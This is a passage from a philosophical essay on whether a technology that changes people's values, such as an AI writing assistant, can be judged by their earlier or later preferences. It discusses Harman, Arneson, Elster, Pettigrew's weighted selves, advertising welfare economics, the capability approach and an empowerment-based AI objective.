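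One of Harman's cases is closer to Ruth's. Someone is considering joining the army reserves in peacetime. He doesn't mind being lazy and likes challenging authority, but he knows that the army would make him tough and respectful, and that he would then value those traits. Harman rejects the argument that he should enlist because he will be glad he did.

A defender of later values has a good reply to the pregnancy case. Being glad that something happened is different from judging oneself better off for it. Harman herself says that a woman who became a mother at fourteen can love her child, be glad he exists, and still accept that her life would have gone better if she had waited. Thaler and Sunstein's test is worded in terms of being better off, so such a mother might judge that her decision fails it and still be glad of the decision. The reply suits hedonists more than preference theorists,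 who have to separate the mother's preferences about her own life from her preferences about her child. For a parent, the two may be hard to separate. The reply is also weaker in the recruit's case, because he would probably say that the army had made him better off.

Harman accepts that later gladness can sometimes be evidence that a choice was better. In her example, she is choosing between working on a paper and going to a film, and she predicts that she will be glad if she works. She can reasonably conclude that she should work, because her gladness would be a response to working having been the better choice. The gladness is evidence that working was better, but does not make it better. This evidence fails if the later attitude would be unreasonable or based on misleading information. It also fails if the attitude would come from attachment to someone, or from being unable to identify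 with the person one would otherwise have been. After a year with the assistant, Ruth may find it hard to identify with the person she would have been if she had kept writing everything herself.

Companies and governments predict that other people will approve of changes made to them. *Transforming Others* (Howard 2015) examines this kind of prediction through a story about an old circus clown whose father broke his legs when he was a child so that he would walk comically. The clown blessed his father for it, but the father would not have been justified even if he could have predicted this. Howard objects to considering only the attitudes that would follow from the favoured action. The father should also have considered how his son would feel if he acted differently. A son with sound legs would presumably have been glad to have them, so the father's prediction does little to justify breaking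 them.

### The pill that changes tastes

The philosopher Richard Arneson describes a case in which later approval depends on neither love of a particular person nor a mistake about the facts. He imagines that he is married to Sam, close to his family and friends, and devoted to philosophy and mountain biking. Someone offers him a pill that would instantly replace his desires for these things with desires for casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. The new desires are so easy to satisfy that he would get more of what he wants over his lifetime if he took the pill.

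Ideal reflection does not seem to help. After taking the pill, Arneson would remember Sam, understand exactly what he had given up, and not want it back. If we judge by his later values, the pill was good for him, though Sam's loss is a separate matter. John Rawls objected that theories of this kind treat people as "bare persons", ready to drop any attachment when another life promises more satisfaction.

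If the pill changed everything about Arneson at once, a defender might be right to say that it replaces him with somebody else and so doesn't benefit him. But a milder pill could take away only his love of Sam and of philosophy, leaving his memory, intelligence and temperament alone. That wouldn't replace him, since people fall out of love without becoming someone else.

A defender of the later-values view could also accept that the pill is good for the man in Arneson's case. Some people would welcome a similar pill, such as someone whose love will never be returned, and some Buddhist practices aim to loosen desires that cause suffering. But in both examples, the person already wants to be rid of the desire. Arneson's case is hard for the later-values view because the man wants to keep his desire.

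Preference theorists can avoid the result by counting only the desires that a person already has or would have had anyway. A company that gives its customers a craving and then satisfies it would not have benefited them. But the reader's love of novels was also new, so this rule would seem to exclude it too. A defender can answer that the reader was always disposed to enjoy stories and the class let him discover this, whereas the pill gives Arneson dispositions he never had. This is plausible, but it makes the benefit depend on what the man was like before he learned to read, so his later approval is no longer enough to show that he benefited.

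### Preferences that adapt to circumstances

No such pill exists, but hardship and habit can have a similar effect over years. Jon Elster's 1983 book *Sour Grapes* uses the example of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox has an adaptive preference, formed by adjusting to what is available or imposed. Elster distinguished this from deliberately cultivating tastes that one can satisfy, since frustration changes what the fox wants without his noticing.

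The economist Amartya Sen worried that surveys of satisfaction make the lives of poor or oppressed people look better than they are, because people who are deprived for long enough may stop wanting what they cannot have and take pleasure in small mercies. One of his examples was a survey in Bengal after the famine of 1943, in which widows complained of ill health far less than widowers, although widows were a particularly deprived group. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum described malnourished women in southern India who had no reliable supply of clean water and showed no anger about it until a government programme encouraged them to expect more. Sen and Nussbaum both concluded that public policy needs a standard besides what people want.

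Ruth is not deprived in this way, and the assistant gave her an extra option. But if her colleagues all use assistants and her funders start expecting answers within the hour, she can no longer choose to write slowly and keep her job, and she may then stop wanting to write slowly.

Not every preference formed like this is suspect. Someone who realises at twenty-five that he will never play professional football, and comes to love coaching children, has adapted to what was possible, and his life is better for it. The philosopher Donald Bruckner argues that many adaptive preferences are rational and worth pursuing, and that the person's own appraisal can distinguish them from the others. This test is plausible for the coach, but it helps less with the pill, because Arneson's appraisal would have changed along with his tastes.

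The label can also be insulting. Many deaf adults are glad to be deaf, and Elizabeth Barnes, whose work Harman discusses, criticises the view that they are merely making the best of a bad situation. Harman agrees that nothing need be wrong with their preference, since it is reasonable to value traits that have shaped one's character. She still thinks deafness is worse than hearing and that the preference does not show otherwise. Howard does not share that view and says Harman would need a much fuller argument that the experiences deafness makes possible do not outweigh what it takes away. Anyone who calls a preference sour grapes needs an independent reason to think that what the person lacks is good.

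The defence of adapted preferences supports the limited conclusion that people may be better off adapting to their circumstances than resenting them. A widow who has stopped minding her poverty may be better off than one who is equally poor and bitter about it, but she may still be much worse off than if she had enough to eat. Similarly, if Ruth cannot avoid using an assistant at work, it may be good for her that she has come to like it. Whether the assistant's arrival was good for her depends on how her life compares with the one she would have had without it.

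### Learning or mere adjustment

Ruth's later approval alone does not show whether she resembles the man who learned to read or the fox, since both changed their minds. Elster suggested that learning tends to last, while adjustment tends to reverse when circumstances do. If Ruth gave up the assistant for six months and came to love slow writing again, her December preference was probably an adjustment. But if she still wanted the assistant back, that would not prove she had learned anything. Addicts go on wanting the drug, and she might want the assistant only because she could no longer manage without it.

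Her reasons are a better guide. Suppose she says that her brother has found her letters kinder since she began using the assistant. She could have cared about that in January if she had known it, so she has learned a fact that bears on her old values. If she can say only that first drafts no longer matter to her, she may just have adjusted. This test is not conclusive, because someone who has come to love poetry may also struggle to explain its appeal to anyone who hasn't. In his case, it helps to know whether he can still enjoy what he used to read, as Mill would require, and whether he would have come to approve of anything he had been given. Some philosophers would add that he must have directed the change himself.

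How strongly Ruth's approval suggests that the assistant benefited her depends on how likely she would have been to approve if it had harmed her. Suppose, with invented figures, that 99% of users who benefit from an assistant later approve of it, and 90% of those it harms do too. If benefit and harm were equally likely to begin with, Ruth's approval raises the probability that she benefited from 50% to only about 52%, while her disapproval would lower it to about 9%. When a product makes almost everyone like it, users' approval is therefore weak evidence that it benefits them, and their complaints deserve close attention.

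This calculation assumes that a user can approve of the assistant and still be worse off for it. Hedonists and objective list theorists can accept this. The simplest later-values view rules it out, because on that view a user who approves on reflection has benefited by definition. The same would be true of Arneson after the pill. The possibility matters in practice because there are signs that users approve more of some disempowering conversations with AI systems.

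If users' approval counts as evidence, it also matters which users give it. A company that surveys its subscribers in December will miss the people who cancelled in June, and they may include the only users who have lived with the assistant and then without it.

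## Weighing earlier and later values together

One solution is to require that a change be acceptable under both the earlier and the later values. Ruth's January values could then rule out anything the assistant had merely taught her to like, and her December values could rule out anything she turned out to hate. Pettigrew considers repairing Thaler and Sunstein's test this way, so that people would be asked its question before the nudge as well as after it.

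He illustrates the repair with a case he calls Happy Parent. A man is deciding whether to adopt a child. He slightly prefers to stay child-free, which leaves him time for friends and volunteering and money for causes he cares about. But he has talked to enough parents to know that if he adopts, he will probably love the child so much that he would not want his old life back. If the government nudged him into adopting, he would be glad of it afterwards, so the nudge would pass the original test. It would fail the repaired test, which also counts his earlier values.

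The double requirement is strict, since it would also rule out the literacy class for the man who saw no point in books. Carroll and colleagues are stricter still, requiring approval under every possible set of values. Pettigrew, though, objects that the double requirement permits too much. In a second case, Unhappy Parent, a man values the prospect of parenthood very highly and the prospect of staying child-free almost as highly. If he adopts, he will come to think little of his life as a parent and even less of the child-free alternative. He wants to adopt and is glad afterwards that he did, so adopting meets the double requirement. Yet he would surely do better to stay child-free, with a slight regret, than to lead a life he hardly values.

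Technology could do something similar. Suppose the assistant leaves Ruth dissatisfied with her work, her friends and her evenings, but even more dissatisfied at the thought of managing without it. Its maker could truthfully tell a regulator that she wanted it in January and wanted to keep it in December.

Pettigrew's case builds on work by Krister Bykvist, who in *Prudence for changing selves* (2006) imagines a man considering marriage who knows that he will prefer being unmarried if he marries, and being married if he doesn't. Whatever he does, he will wish he had chosen differently, unlike the people Paul and Sunstein worried about, who would be happy with either choice. Bykvist concludes that what a person should do depends on how he would feel about each life while leading it, not on how he would feel about a life he never led.

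In the notation used for Ruth, this means comparing u_L(A) with u_W(B), so that each life gets its score from the person who would live it. The unhappy parent should then stay child-free, because he would value that life far more while living it than he would value parenthood as a parent. But Ruth's January opinion of life with the assistant would not count at all, since she isn't living that life in January, and Pettigrew wants to keep some role for that opinion.

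### A weighted average of selves

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, treats a person as a group whose members are her past, present and future selves, where a self is simply the person at one time. Her present self chooses on behalf of the whole group, much as a government chooses for citizens who want different things. Each self places some value on each possible life as a whole. The chooser gives every self a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and averages their values. With one present and one future self, the sum is

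value of a life = (present weight × present value) + (future weight × future value).

The future value comes from the self who would exist in that life, as in Bykvist's comparison. Pettigrew averages only values, and the chooser relies on her present beliefs for matters of fact, such as how likely she is to change.

He gives both parents illustrative numbers:

| | Happy Parent: child-free life | Happy Parent: life as a parent | Unhappy Parent: child-free life | Unhappy Parent: life as a parent |
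|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before choosing | 12 | 8 | 120 | 128 |
| After adopting | 4 | 128 | 8 | 12 |
| After staying child-free | 12 | 8 | 120 | 128 |

Suppose each man gives three quarters of the weight to his present self and a quarter to his future self. For the happy parent, adopting scores (3/4 × 8) + (1/4 × 128) = 38, and staying child-free scores 12, because he would value that life at 12 throughout. For the unhappy parent, adopting scores (3/4 × 128) + (1/4 × 12) = 99, and staying child-free scores 120. Adopting therefore scores higher than staying child-free for the happy parent, but lower for the unhappy parent.

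A nudge passes Pettigrew's revised test only if these averages favour it both before and after it happens. In the second calculation, the present self is the man who has adopted. If he too gives himself three quarters of the weight, adopting scores 98 for the happy parent and 41 for the unhappy one, so the verdicts stay the same.

Somewhat surprisingly, Pettigrew's own test permits the nudge towards adoption in Happy Parent with these numbers. He first described that nudge as one that seemed illegitimate, and used it to show that the original test was too permissive. He accepts the result, and it has some merit. The same reasoning could justify the literacy class, which an outright veto for earlier values would forbid, and could also justify Ruth's conversations about her family if she came to value them enough.

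### How little weight the future self needs

The happy parent doesn't need to give his future self anything like a quarter of the weight. Let n be the value he places on the child-free life, m the value he now places on parenthood, and k the value he would place on it as a parent. If w is the weight on his future self, adopting wins when

(1 − w)m + wk > n, which means w > (n − m)/(k − m).

With his numbers, the threshold is (12 − 8)/(128 − 8), or 1/30. For the unhappy parent, a similar calculation shows that staying child-free is better whenever the future self gets more than 2/29 of the weight, or about 7%. Any future weight above 7% therefore gives the same results as Pettigrew's weight of one quarter, which suggests that the results don't depend on his choosing a convenient figure.

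The formula is less reassuring about products that make people attached to them. Suppose Ruth in January values life without the assistant at 60 and life with it at 50. If she would later value life with it at 70, and still value life without it at 60, the formula favors the assistant only if her later values get more than half the weight. If she would come to value life with it at 150, that threshold falls to a tenth, and at 1,050 it falls to a hundredth. Her January objection is the same in each case. As long as her later values have any fixed positive weight, a strong enough attachment will outweigh that objection, so a company could pass the test by making the assistant harder to give up.

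In *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, Zinke imagines an extreme case, a machine that deletes all of a person's unsatisfied preferences and gives her the strongest possible preferences for whatever is already the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, she will passionately want it to be even. Zinke also recalls Parfit's example of a man who injects someone with a drug that makes her wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose, and then gives her as many doses as she wants. Few people would envy the woman changed by the machine or the woman given the drug, even though both get a great deal of what they want.

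Pettigrew can deal with the drug fairly easily, because his numbers measure how much a self values a whole life, and someone can crave a dose every morning while thinking very little of life as an addict. A product that changes what people care about most deeply, as Arneson's pill does, is harder for him to deal with, because its users would sincerely value the life it gives them.

Pettigrew's other defence is to let the weights depend on how similar two selves are. He thinks people may reasonably give less weight to a future self whose values are far from their own. In his example, Fernando can now commit a tenth of his pension to charity, but knows he will want the money back after he retires. Pettigrew doesn't think Fernando should give in just because his retired self would want it back very badly. More extreme values would count more strongly against the donation, but they would also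 be further from Fernando's present values and so get less weight. Pettigrew says these two effects balance out.

Whether they do depends on how fast the weight falls. The assistant wins if w × (k − m) is greater than n − m, which for Ruth is 10. If the assistant would raise the value she places on life with it by 20, and her future self gets a quarter of the weight, the product is 5 and the assistant loses. If the weight halves each time the rise doubles, the product stays at 5 and no amount of attachment is enough. But if the weight falls by only a quarter each time, a rise of 40 gives 7.5 and a rise of 80 gives 11.25, so the assistant wins. Pettigrew therefore needs the weight to fall steeply, but the general idea that people care more about similar selves doesn't guarantee this. A steep fall also has a drawback, since it would give very little weight to the later selves of people whom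 education or therapy had changed a great deal for the better.

Zinke considers a simpler rule that we should satisfy the preferences people already have and change them only when that is impossible. It would allow parents to steer a daughter with a terrible voice away from her dream of becoming a pop star, but would not let anyone connect her to the machine. Zinke doubts that a pure preference theory can justify this rule. If only the satisfaction of preferences matters, it should make no difference which preferences came first. The natural reasons for thinking the order matters appeal instead to autonomy or to being the author of one's own preferences.

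### Putting two selves on one scale

All these sums assume that a score of 60 means the same in January as in December. Economists and decision theorists usually measure how strongly someone wants something by the risks she would take to get it. Ruth names the best and worst outcomes she can think of, which are scored 100 and 0. If she thinks some other life is exactly as good as a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst, that life scores 70. This works well enough for January and December separately. But the choice of 0 and 100 was arbitrary both times, so the two sets of scores may not be on the same scale.

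Adding the same amount to all of one self's scores can change the verdict. Suppose we add 100 to both of the unhappy parent's scores after he adopts, so that he values parenthood at 112 and the child-free life at 108. He still prefers parenthood by the same margin and would accept the same gambles. But the average for adopting rises from 99 to 124, which is more than the 120 for staying child-free, so he should now adopt. Calling him unhappy also relies on comparing two selves, because it means that he values his life less than he used to. Anyone who agrees with von Weizsäcker that such comparisons are impossible can't use Pettigrew's average or cite Unhappy Parent as an objection to the double requirement.

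Pettigrew examines several ways to put two selves' values on one scale. Scoring everyone's worst outcome 0 and best outcome 1 gives strange results, because a man who kept imagining more horrible tortures would raise the value he places on a lemon ice cream. Another method is to start from something the person values as much as before, such as chocolate ice cream. But the scores are for whole lives, and any life in which Ruth eats chocolate ice cream also either contains the assistant or doesn't. Ruth could also imagine being each self in turn, but Paul's argument about transformative experience casts doubt on whether people can do that.

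He settles on comparing differences. Ruth might judge in December that the rise in her opinion of life with the assistant is as large as her earlier preference for a job near home over one across town. Two judgements of this kind are enough to fix the scale. This seems reasonable to ask, since people often say they mind something more than they used to, and can say roughly how much more. But Ruth can make these judgements only after the change, relying on her memory of how she used to feel. In January she would have to guess, perhaps from other users' reports.

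Even on a common scale, a lower score doesn't always mean a worse life. Pettigrew describes Cheragh, who is considering writing a novel. It would meet her present literary standards, but writing it would raise those standards, and she would then wish she hadn't bothered. Her later score for the novel would be lower because she had become a better judge. If the assistant taught Ruth to notice weak arguments in her own reports, she might become less satisfied with her work for the same reason. This would lower the average and so count against the assistant.

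### Who sets the weights

Pettigrew leaves the weights mostly to the person choosing. He finds hardly any rule of rationality that fixes them, and the constraints he accepts are closer to moral ones. A person should normally give every self some weight, unless that self's values are abhorrent. She may owe more to future selves whom the decision will especially affect, and to a past self whose sacrifices she now benefits from. For example, if Ruth spent years learning to write well and still benefits from it, her January values might deserve some weight when she renews her subscription in December. She need not weight all her selves equally, and Pettigrew thinks doing so could alienate her from her own decisions.

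In *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, Burri (2022) objects that this freedom makes the theory much less useful as a guide. She invents Fernanda, whose values change in the opposite direction to Fernando's. Fernanda would now like to spend a tenth of her pension on quirky portraits, but knows that after she retires she would rather give it to charity. If values closer to her present ones get more weight, she should commit the money to portraits. Burri thinks it at least as reasonable for Fernanda to give more weight to her retired self, because that self has morally better values. Pettigrew's theory allows this, but it also allows nearly any other choice. Burri still recommends the book to people facing hard decisions, because she doubts that any work in decision theory could do much better.

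Her objection matters more when someone else is choosing. A government that wants to nudge people has to find out what weights they use. Pettigrew thinks it could learn something from what people say, their past choices, and what similar people say and do. If a man says he doesn't recognise himself in the father he would become, he probably gives that future self little weight.

Many people have never decided how much weight to give their earlier and later values. In that case, Pettigrew would allow a nudge only if there is strong evidence that, both before and after the nudge, they would choose weights that favour it. Without this condition, he thinks, governments could shape what their citizens want, which would be wrong for the same reason as party propaganda in schools. He admits that the necessary knowledge is hard to get. A company that profits from its users' attachment also has an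 obvious motive to overestimate the weight they would give their future selves.

The weights can change too. The man who adopts will probably give his life as a parent more weight than he did beforehand, which seems to bring back the original problem of whose view should count. Pettigrew replies that someone choosing on behalf of others must consider what they value, but needn't weigh those values as they would. That may be enough for a man making his own decision, but it helps a regulator less, because the regulator isn't one of the selves and has no weights of its own to use.

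### The debate about advertising

Economists had faced a similar problem with advertising. If an advertisement makes people want a product more, they will pay more for it, and the product will seem to benefit them more. Dixit and Norman (1978), in *Advertising and Welfare*, studied advertising that changes consumers' tastes and concluded that markets produce too much of it, even when welfare is judged by consumers' tastes after the advertising and includes the advertisers' monopoly profits. They considered monopoly, oligopoly (a market with a few large sellers) and monopolistic competition (many firms selling slightly different products).

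A simplified example with invented figures shows how this can happen. A company has 1,000 subscribers who each pay 40 a month and cost 10 a month to serve. One more advertising campaign would attract ten new subscribers and let the company raise its price to 41. This would bring in an extra 1,310 a month after the cost of serving the newcomers, so the company would be willing to spend up to that much on the campaign. But 1,000 of this is the extra 1 that each existing subscriber pays. Even judged by the tastes that the campaign creates, the only new benefit is that ten people each get something worth about 41 to them that costs 10 to provide, a total gain of about 310. If the campaign costs nearly 1,310 a month, it wastes about 1,000 a month.

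More generally, a small increase in advertising changes total welfare, measured by the later tastes, by

change in profit − (number of units sold × rise in price).

A company that maximises its profit keeps advertising until a little more would add nothing to profit. If advertising raises the price, the last of it makes subscribers pay more while adding almost nothing to profit, so it does more harm than good even by the later tastes. The net harm looks greater still by the earlier tastes, because the new subscribers did not then think the service was worth 40. This result is unusual in the argument over whose values should count, because it doesn't require choosing between the two sets of tastes.

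*Advertising and Welfare*, Shapiro's (1980) comment on the article, shows that the analysis fails when there is more than one consumer. The analysis assumes that before the campaign, the product was already going to the people who would value it most by the later tastes. Suppose instead that the higher price makes 100 subscribers leave, and that 110 people join who have come to value the service at 60. By the later tastes, 100 subscriptions have moved from people who value them at about 40 to people who value them at 60, a gain of about 2,000, which is more than the campaign costs. By the earlier tastes, the same move is a loss, because the people who left used to value the service more than the people who joined. So when consumers differ, the choice between earlier and later tastes can matter again.

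Both calculations hold one set of tastes fixed and measure who gets what, so neither counts the possibility that the campaign makes existing subscribers enjoy the service more. Counting it would mean comparing their satisfaction under the new tastes and the old ones, which brings back the problem of finding a common scale. The comparison could also count against advertising. A campaign might make people dissatisfied with everything they own and only slightly less dissatisfied once they have bought the product, which would leave them in much the same position as the unhappy parent.

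The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy avoid the problem by denying that tastes change. In *A Simple Theory of Advertising as a Good or Bad* (1993), they treat an advertisement and the product it promotes as complements, which make each other more valuable, as bread and butter do. On this view, people always preferred the advertised product to the same product without the advertising. With tastes fixed, economists can use ordinary cost-benefit analysis and count the advertisement itself as something people would pay to have or avoid.

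The same approach could explain part of the change in Ruth's preferences over the year. Perhaps she always preferred an assistant she had learned to use well to one she hadn't, and twelve months of practice made her assistant more valuable to her. But that can't explain the split cases. If Ruth in January and Ruth in December both understand what each life would contain and still rank the two lives in opposite orders, no single set of stable tastes can produce both rankings.

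## Judging by goods that count whatever users value

A person's earlier and later values often agree. A man with a ruptured appendix benefits from surgery by the values he holds beforehand and by almost any he might hold afterwards, because he has to be alive to pursue most goals. We can therefore judge that the surgery benefits him without choosing between his earlier and later values. Relief from hunger, disease and severe poverty is similar, because almost every plan for a life requires food, health and some money.

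Saving a life also avoids a problem Paul and Sunstein found in other large changes, which is that people might be happy whichever way they chose. If the man dies, he will have no later self who could be glad he went without surgery.

A technology that brings this kind of relief may therefore be justified even if it changes people. If a malaria drug also made patients slightly less fond of music, most people in danger from malaria would still take it, and they would be glad of it later. The relief has to outweigh the change by both their present and their later values, but they do not have to welcome the change itself. Relief does not always outweigh people's other values. Some Jehovah's Witnesses would rather die than accept a blood transfusion, and many parents might refuse the malaria drug if it made them indifferent to their children.

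### Who can claim the benefits

In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a London family of barber-surgeons, developed obstetric forceps, which could save mothers and babies in difficult births. They kept the design secret for more than three generations to protect their business. In 1959, by contrast, Volvo let other carmakers use its new three-point seat belt without paying royalties. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, use these stories to introduce their claim that everyone in the world is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology.

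One of Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's arguments appeals to human rights to basic goods such as food, health care and shelter. One person in ten lives on less than about $3 a day, and over a billion people lack essential goods and services. The argument assumes very little about what people will come to value, because they will need food and medicine whatever they value. But Gabriel and Kasirzadeh call it "capped", because it supports no further claim once people's basic needs are met. They also doubt that many standard uses of AI are yet necessary for meeting those needs.

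The cap can move. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh point out that what people can claim as a right depends partly on their era, so if AI makes better health and education easier to provide, people may become entitled to more of both. That seems reasonable, but it means a technology can help raise the standard by which people judge it. Someone without internet access may now struggle to apply for a job, though nobody needed it in 1950. Meeting a need that the technology created is a weaker justification than saving a woman in labour.

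Two of their other arguments cover benefits well beyond basic needs, with no upper limit. One is based on beneficence, the duty to do a great deal of good when it requires comparatively little sacrifice, and the other on the unfairness of letting people's birthplace decide their prospects. Beyond basic needs, it matters again whose values decide what counts as a benefit. The entitlement also applies only to technologies that can be expected to create enormous value. It is mainly a claim about who should share that value, so the case that a technology is worth having must be made separately.

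### More years for people alive now

Bostrom tries to make that case for superintelligence. He compares developing it to a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most deaths from disease and ageing. The old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch, so giving priority to the worst off would strengthen the case for hurrying.

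His models contain no term for a change in people's values. When he allows for people's reluctance to gamble with their lives, he appeals to the preferences most people have now.

One of Bostrom's own examples shows how hard it is to choose his weights for quality of life. Researchers asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of a remaining year they would give up to spend the rest in excellent health. More than two thirds would give up a month at most, so they valued a year in their present state at eleven twelfths of a healthy year or more. Their surrogate decision-makers underestimated this reluctance, and patients who were still alive a year later would give up even less time. Bostrom trusts the patients because they know what their lives are like, while a sceptic might say that they have adapted to illness. Either way, they wanted to stay alive, which supports the argument from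 relief. But the weight depended on who was asked, and nobody can yet ask people who are living after superintelligence.

In an online discussion of the paper, a commenter objected that ordinary people also care about things life expectancy leaves out, such as living in a world they understand. Bostrom agreed and said his analysis might be one component of a more complex view.

### Happiness and rising aspirations

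Hedonists can apply the same standard before and after a technology changes its users, but people can become content by expecting less. People who have stopped complaining still suffer from hunger and pain, so relieving these usually does more good than lowering expectations. But if lower expectations make people feel as good as better conditions would, a hedonist has no reason to prefer the better conditions.

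Rising aspirations cause the opposite problem. Berggren (2026), in *Happiness, Higher Wants, and Policy Evaluation*, draws on the philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer's idea that people expect more as their circumstances improve, so their satisfaction fades. He combines it with the economist Frank Knight's idea that part of a good life is learning to want better and more demanding things. People in the model can invest in refining their standards, which is good in itself but also makes them judge their own lives more harshly. If personal development has any positive value, the best path includes sustained growth and rising expectations, and people on it may report less satisfaction while leading better lives.

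An example with invented figures shows the conflict. Suppose Ruth's satisfaction with her writing is its quality minus the quality she thinks it should have. Her writing starts at 6 and her standard at 8, so her satisfaction is −2. A demanding course would raise her writing to 7 and her standard to 10, lowering her satisfaction to −3. The assistant would leave her own writing at 6 but lower her standard to 5, raising her satisfaction to 1. The assistant would therefore rank first in a satisfaction survey and the course last.

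Suppose that having high standards is good for Ruth in itself, and that each point of her standard adds 1 to her welfare. The course then scores 7, while the assistant and doing nothing each score 6. If each point adds only 0.5, the assistant scores highest again. We can't tell from her satisfaction which figure is right. Ruth would probably choose a higher one in January than in December, so Berggren's approach makes the value of refined standards explicit but doesn't settle the disagreement about it.

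A company could also use it as an excuse by claiming that its dissatisfied users had grown as people. Berggren recommends that governments supplement satisfaction surveys with measures of how expectations are changing and with indicators of meaning and personal growth. A company that makes this claim should have to produce the same kind of evidence.

Some hedonists would say the example measures the wrong thing. Plant (2025) uses "happiness" to mean pleasure and contrasts it with life satisfaction, which is a judgement about how one's life is going. Someone can enjoy most of her days and still judge that she has wasted her talent. So the course could lower Ruth's satisfaction with her writing without making her days less pleasant. A preference theorist would want to know whether Ruth is getting what she wants, which neither measure shows. Adler (2013) argues in *Happiness Surveys and Public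 Policy* that such surveys are poor evidence of how well people's preferences are satisfied, partly because people also want things outside their own minds. Ruth may want her brother to receive letters she actually wrote, but her mood would be the same if she only believed she had written them.

### When the numbers change their meaning

Even a good question about happiness may not produce comparable answers. Gasper (2007), in *Uncounted or Illusory Blessings?*, reports that people's stated satisfaction hardly rises once incomes pass a fairly high level, and that it often responds little to other improvements too. People's lives may feel no better because their aspirations have kept pace. Or their lives may feel better, but they now use the scale more strictly and expect more before they answer 8 out of 10.

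Survey researchers look for the second kind of change in several ways:

- **Vignettes.** People rate their own lives and also the lives of fictional characters described in a few lines. Suppose Ruth gives herself 6 in January and a fictional woman called Anna 5, and in December gives herself 7 and Anna 6. Anna's life has not changed, so Ruth may simply have become more generous with her numbers.
- **Second ratings of the past.** In December Ruth rates her life in January again. If she gave it 6 at the time and now gives it 4, she may have become stricter.
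- **Calibration questions.** Ruth rates something that researchers can measure, such as how dark a grey circle is. This shows whether she tends to use the ends of the scale or stay near the middle.
- **Comparison with behaviour.** Researchers check whether people who rate their jobs at 4 are as likely to quit as people with the same rating were ten years ago.

Each method depends on an assumption. People often believe they used to be worse off, whatever they said at the time, so their second ratings may reflect faulty memories. The number of people who quit also depends on how many other jobs are available. A calibration question can miss a change that affects only how people rate their lives.

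A more important limitation here is that vignettes alone can't distinguish a change in how Ruth uses the rating scale from a change in her values. If the assistant has taught her that a life is going well when everything gets done quickly, she may rate Anna higher for that reason. A researcher who "corrected" for that higher rating would remove the change under study. To tell which change had occurred, the researcher would have to ask Ruth why she rated Anna as she did, or also measure something less dependent on her values, such as how many hours a week she is in pain.

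### Lists and capabilities

An objective list gives less weight to such reports, so a technology can't pass its test by lowering aspirations or changing how people answer surveys. Sen and Nussbaum developed a version that leaves more to the individual by looking at capabilities, meaning what a person is able to do and be. Sen compares someone who is fasting with someone who is starving. Both go without food, but only the person fasting could eat. On this view, the women in southern India lacked something important when they had no clean water, even though they did not complain. The view does not require anyone to make them drink it.

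Under the capability approach, Ruth must still be able to write a eulogy alone if she wants to, but she never has to do it. This allows for more change in her values than a list of achievements would. She can come to love speed, as long as she could also live in other ways.

But somebody has to decide which capabilities matter. Nussbaum listed ten, including bodily health, play, friendship and other ties, and practical reason, which covers forming one's own idea of a good life and reflecting on it critically. Sen preferred to leave the list to public discussion. Both methods rely on people who hold the values of their time. For example, a panel of English gentlemen in 1850 might well have listed piety, and might not have thought of women's control over their own property.

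A present-day panel can reduce this risk by keeping its items general. Few societies have thought health or companionship worthless. But general items leave more cases undecided. "Being able to express oneself" could cover both a letter Ruth wrote and a letter she only approved. The panel must also say which capabilities matter more when the assistant adds some and removes others. Ruth may gain the ability to write to funders in Portuguese, for example, and lose the ability to start writing from a blank page.

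The panel also has to decide whether later panels may revise the list. A fixed list locks in present values, but if the list can be revised, a later panel could delete an item because the technology has made everyone stop caring about it. I expect a revisable list to work better when some of the people revising it have not used the technology, but there may be no such people if everyone uses it.

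*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* proposes limits on how far one good can replace another. It measures a technology's value by what it adds to people's lasting capabilities to flourish, compared with what would have happened without the technology. Below certain critical thresholds, a gain in one area can't make up for a loss in another, so extra income couldn't compensate people for losing nearly all control over their own lives. Anyone using the theory must state, among other things, the thresholds, the baseline and a legitimate procedure for deciding. The thresholds protect people from extreme losses, but present judges again have to choose them.

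### Keeping many goals within reach

Perhaps an AI system could avoid this problem by protecting people's ability to pursue almost any goal. Heitzig and Potham (2026) draw on the capability approach to develop this idea mathematically in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. Their AI is not given people's actual goals and does not try to infer them, because goals change and are hard to identify. It uses a model of the world and a model of how people would behave given various possible goals.

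A goal here is a description of what someone might like the world to be like. For each possible goal, the AI estimates C, the chance that the person would attain it, with a discount for delay. It then combines these chances into a measure of the person's power:

power = log₂(C₁² + C₂² + C₃² + …)

If Ruth could be sure of attaining whichever of four goals she chose, her power would be log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If she had only an even chance with each, the sum would be 4 × ¼ = 1 and her power would be 0. Squaring the chances makes reliable options count for more. (Heitzig and Potham allow other exponents above 1 but argue that 2 is a natural choice.)

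The AI then aims for people to have high power, across everyone and over time. It gives more weight to people with little power, and some losses to one person can't be offset by any gain to another who started with equal power. Heitzig and Potham expect an AI with this aim to communicate well, accept correction and avoid irreversible changes. They plan to test the approach in a companion paper, so for now these are theoretical predictions.

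The AI gains nothing by making Ruth want what she already has. Her goals in January and December both belong to the set of possible goals, and each counts the same whether or not she holds it. Her measured power falls if she loses the ability to write alone, but not if she only stops wanting to. To that extent, the proposal avoids choosing between her earlier and later values.

However, the result depends on how the designers divide up the possible goals. Suppose the set contains ten goals about sending different kinds of letters quickly and one about writing alone. The assistant raises Ruth's chance of attaining each of the ten from 0.5 to 0.9, and lowers her chance of writing alone from 1 to 0.2. The sum of the squared chances rises from 3.5 to about 8.1, so her power increases. If the designers instead treat the ten kinds of letter as one goal, with the same chances, the sum falls from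 1.25 to 0.85 and her power decreases, even though the assistant has changed her life in the same way.

Heitzig and Potham suggest deriving the set of goals from what language models have learned about the goals people generally have. That avoids collecting data on Ruth in particular, but the set might then divide today's common goals more finely, and so give them more weight, than goals people have not yet thought of. They also describe a version that doesn't require a separately chosen set.

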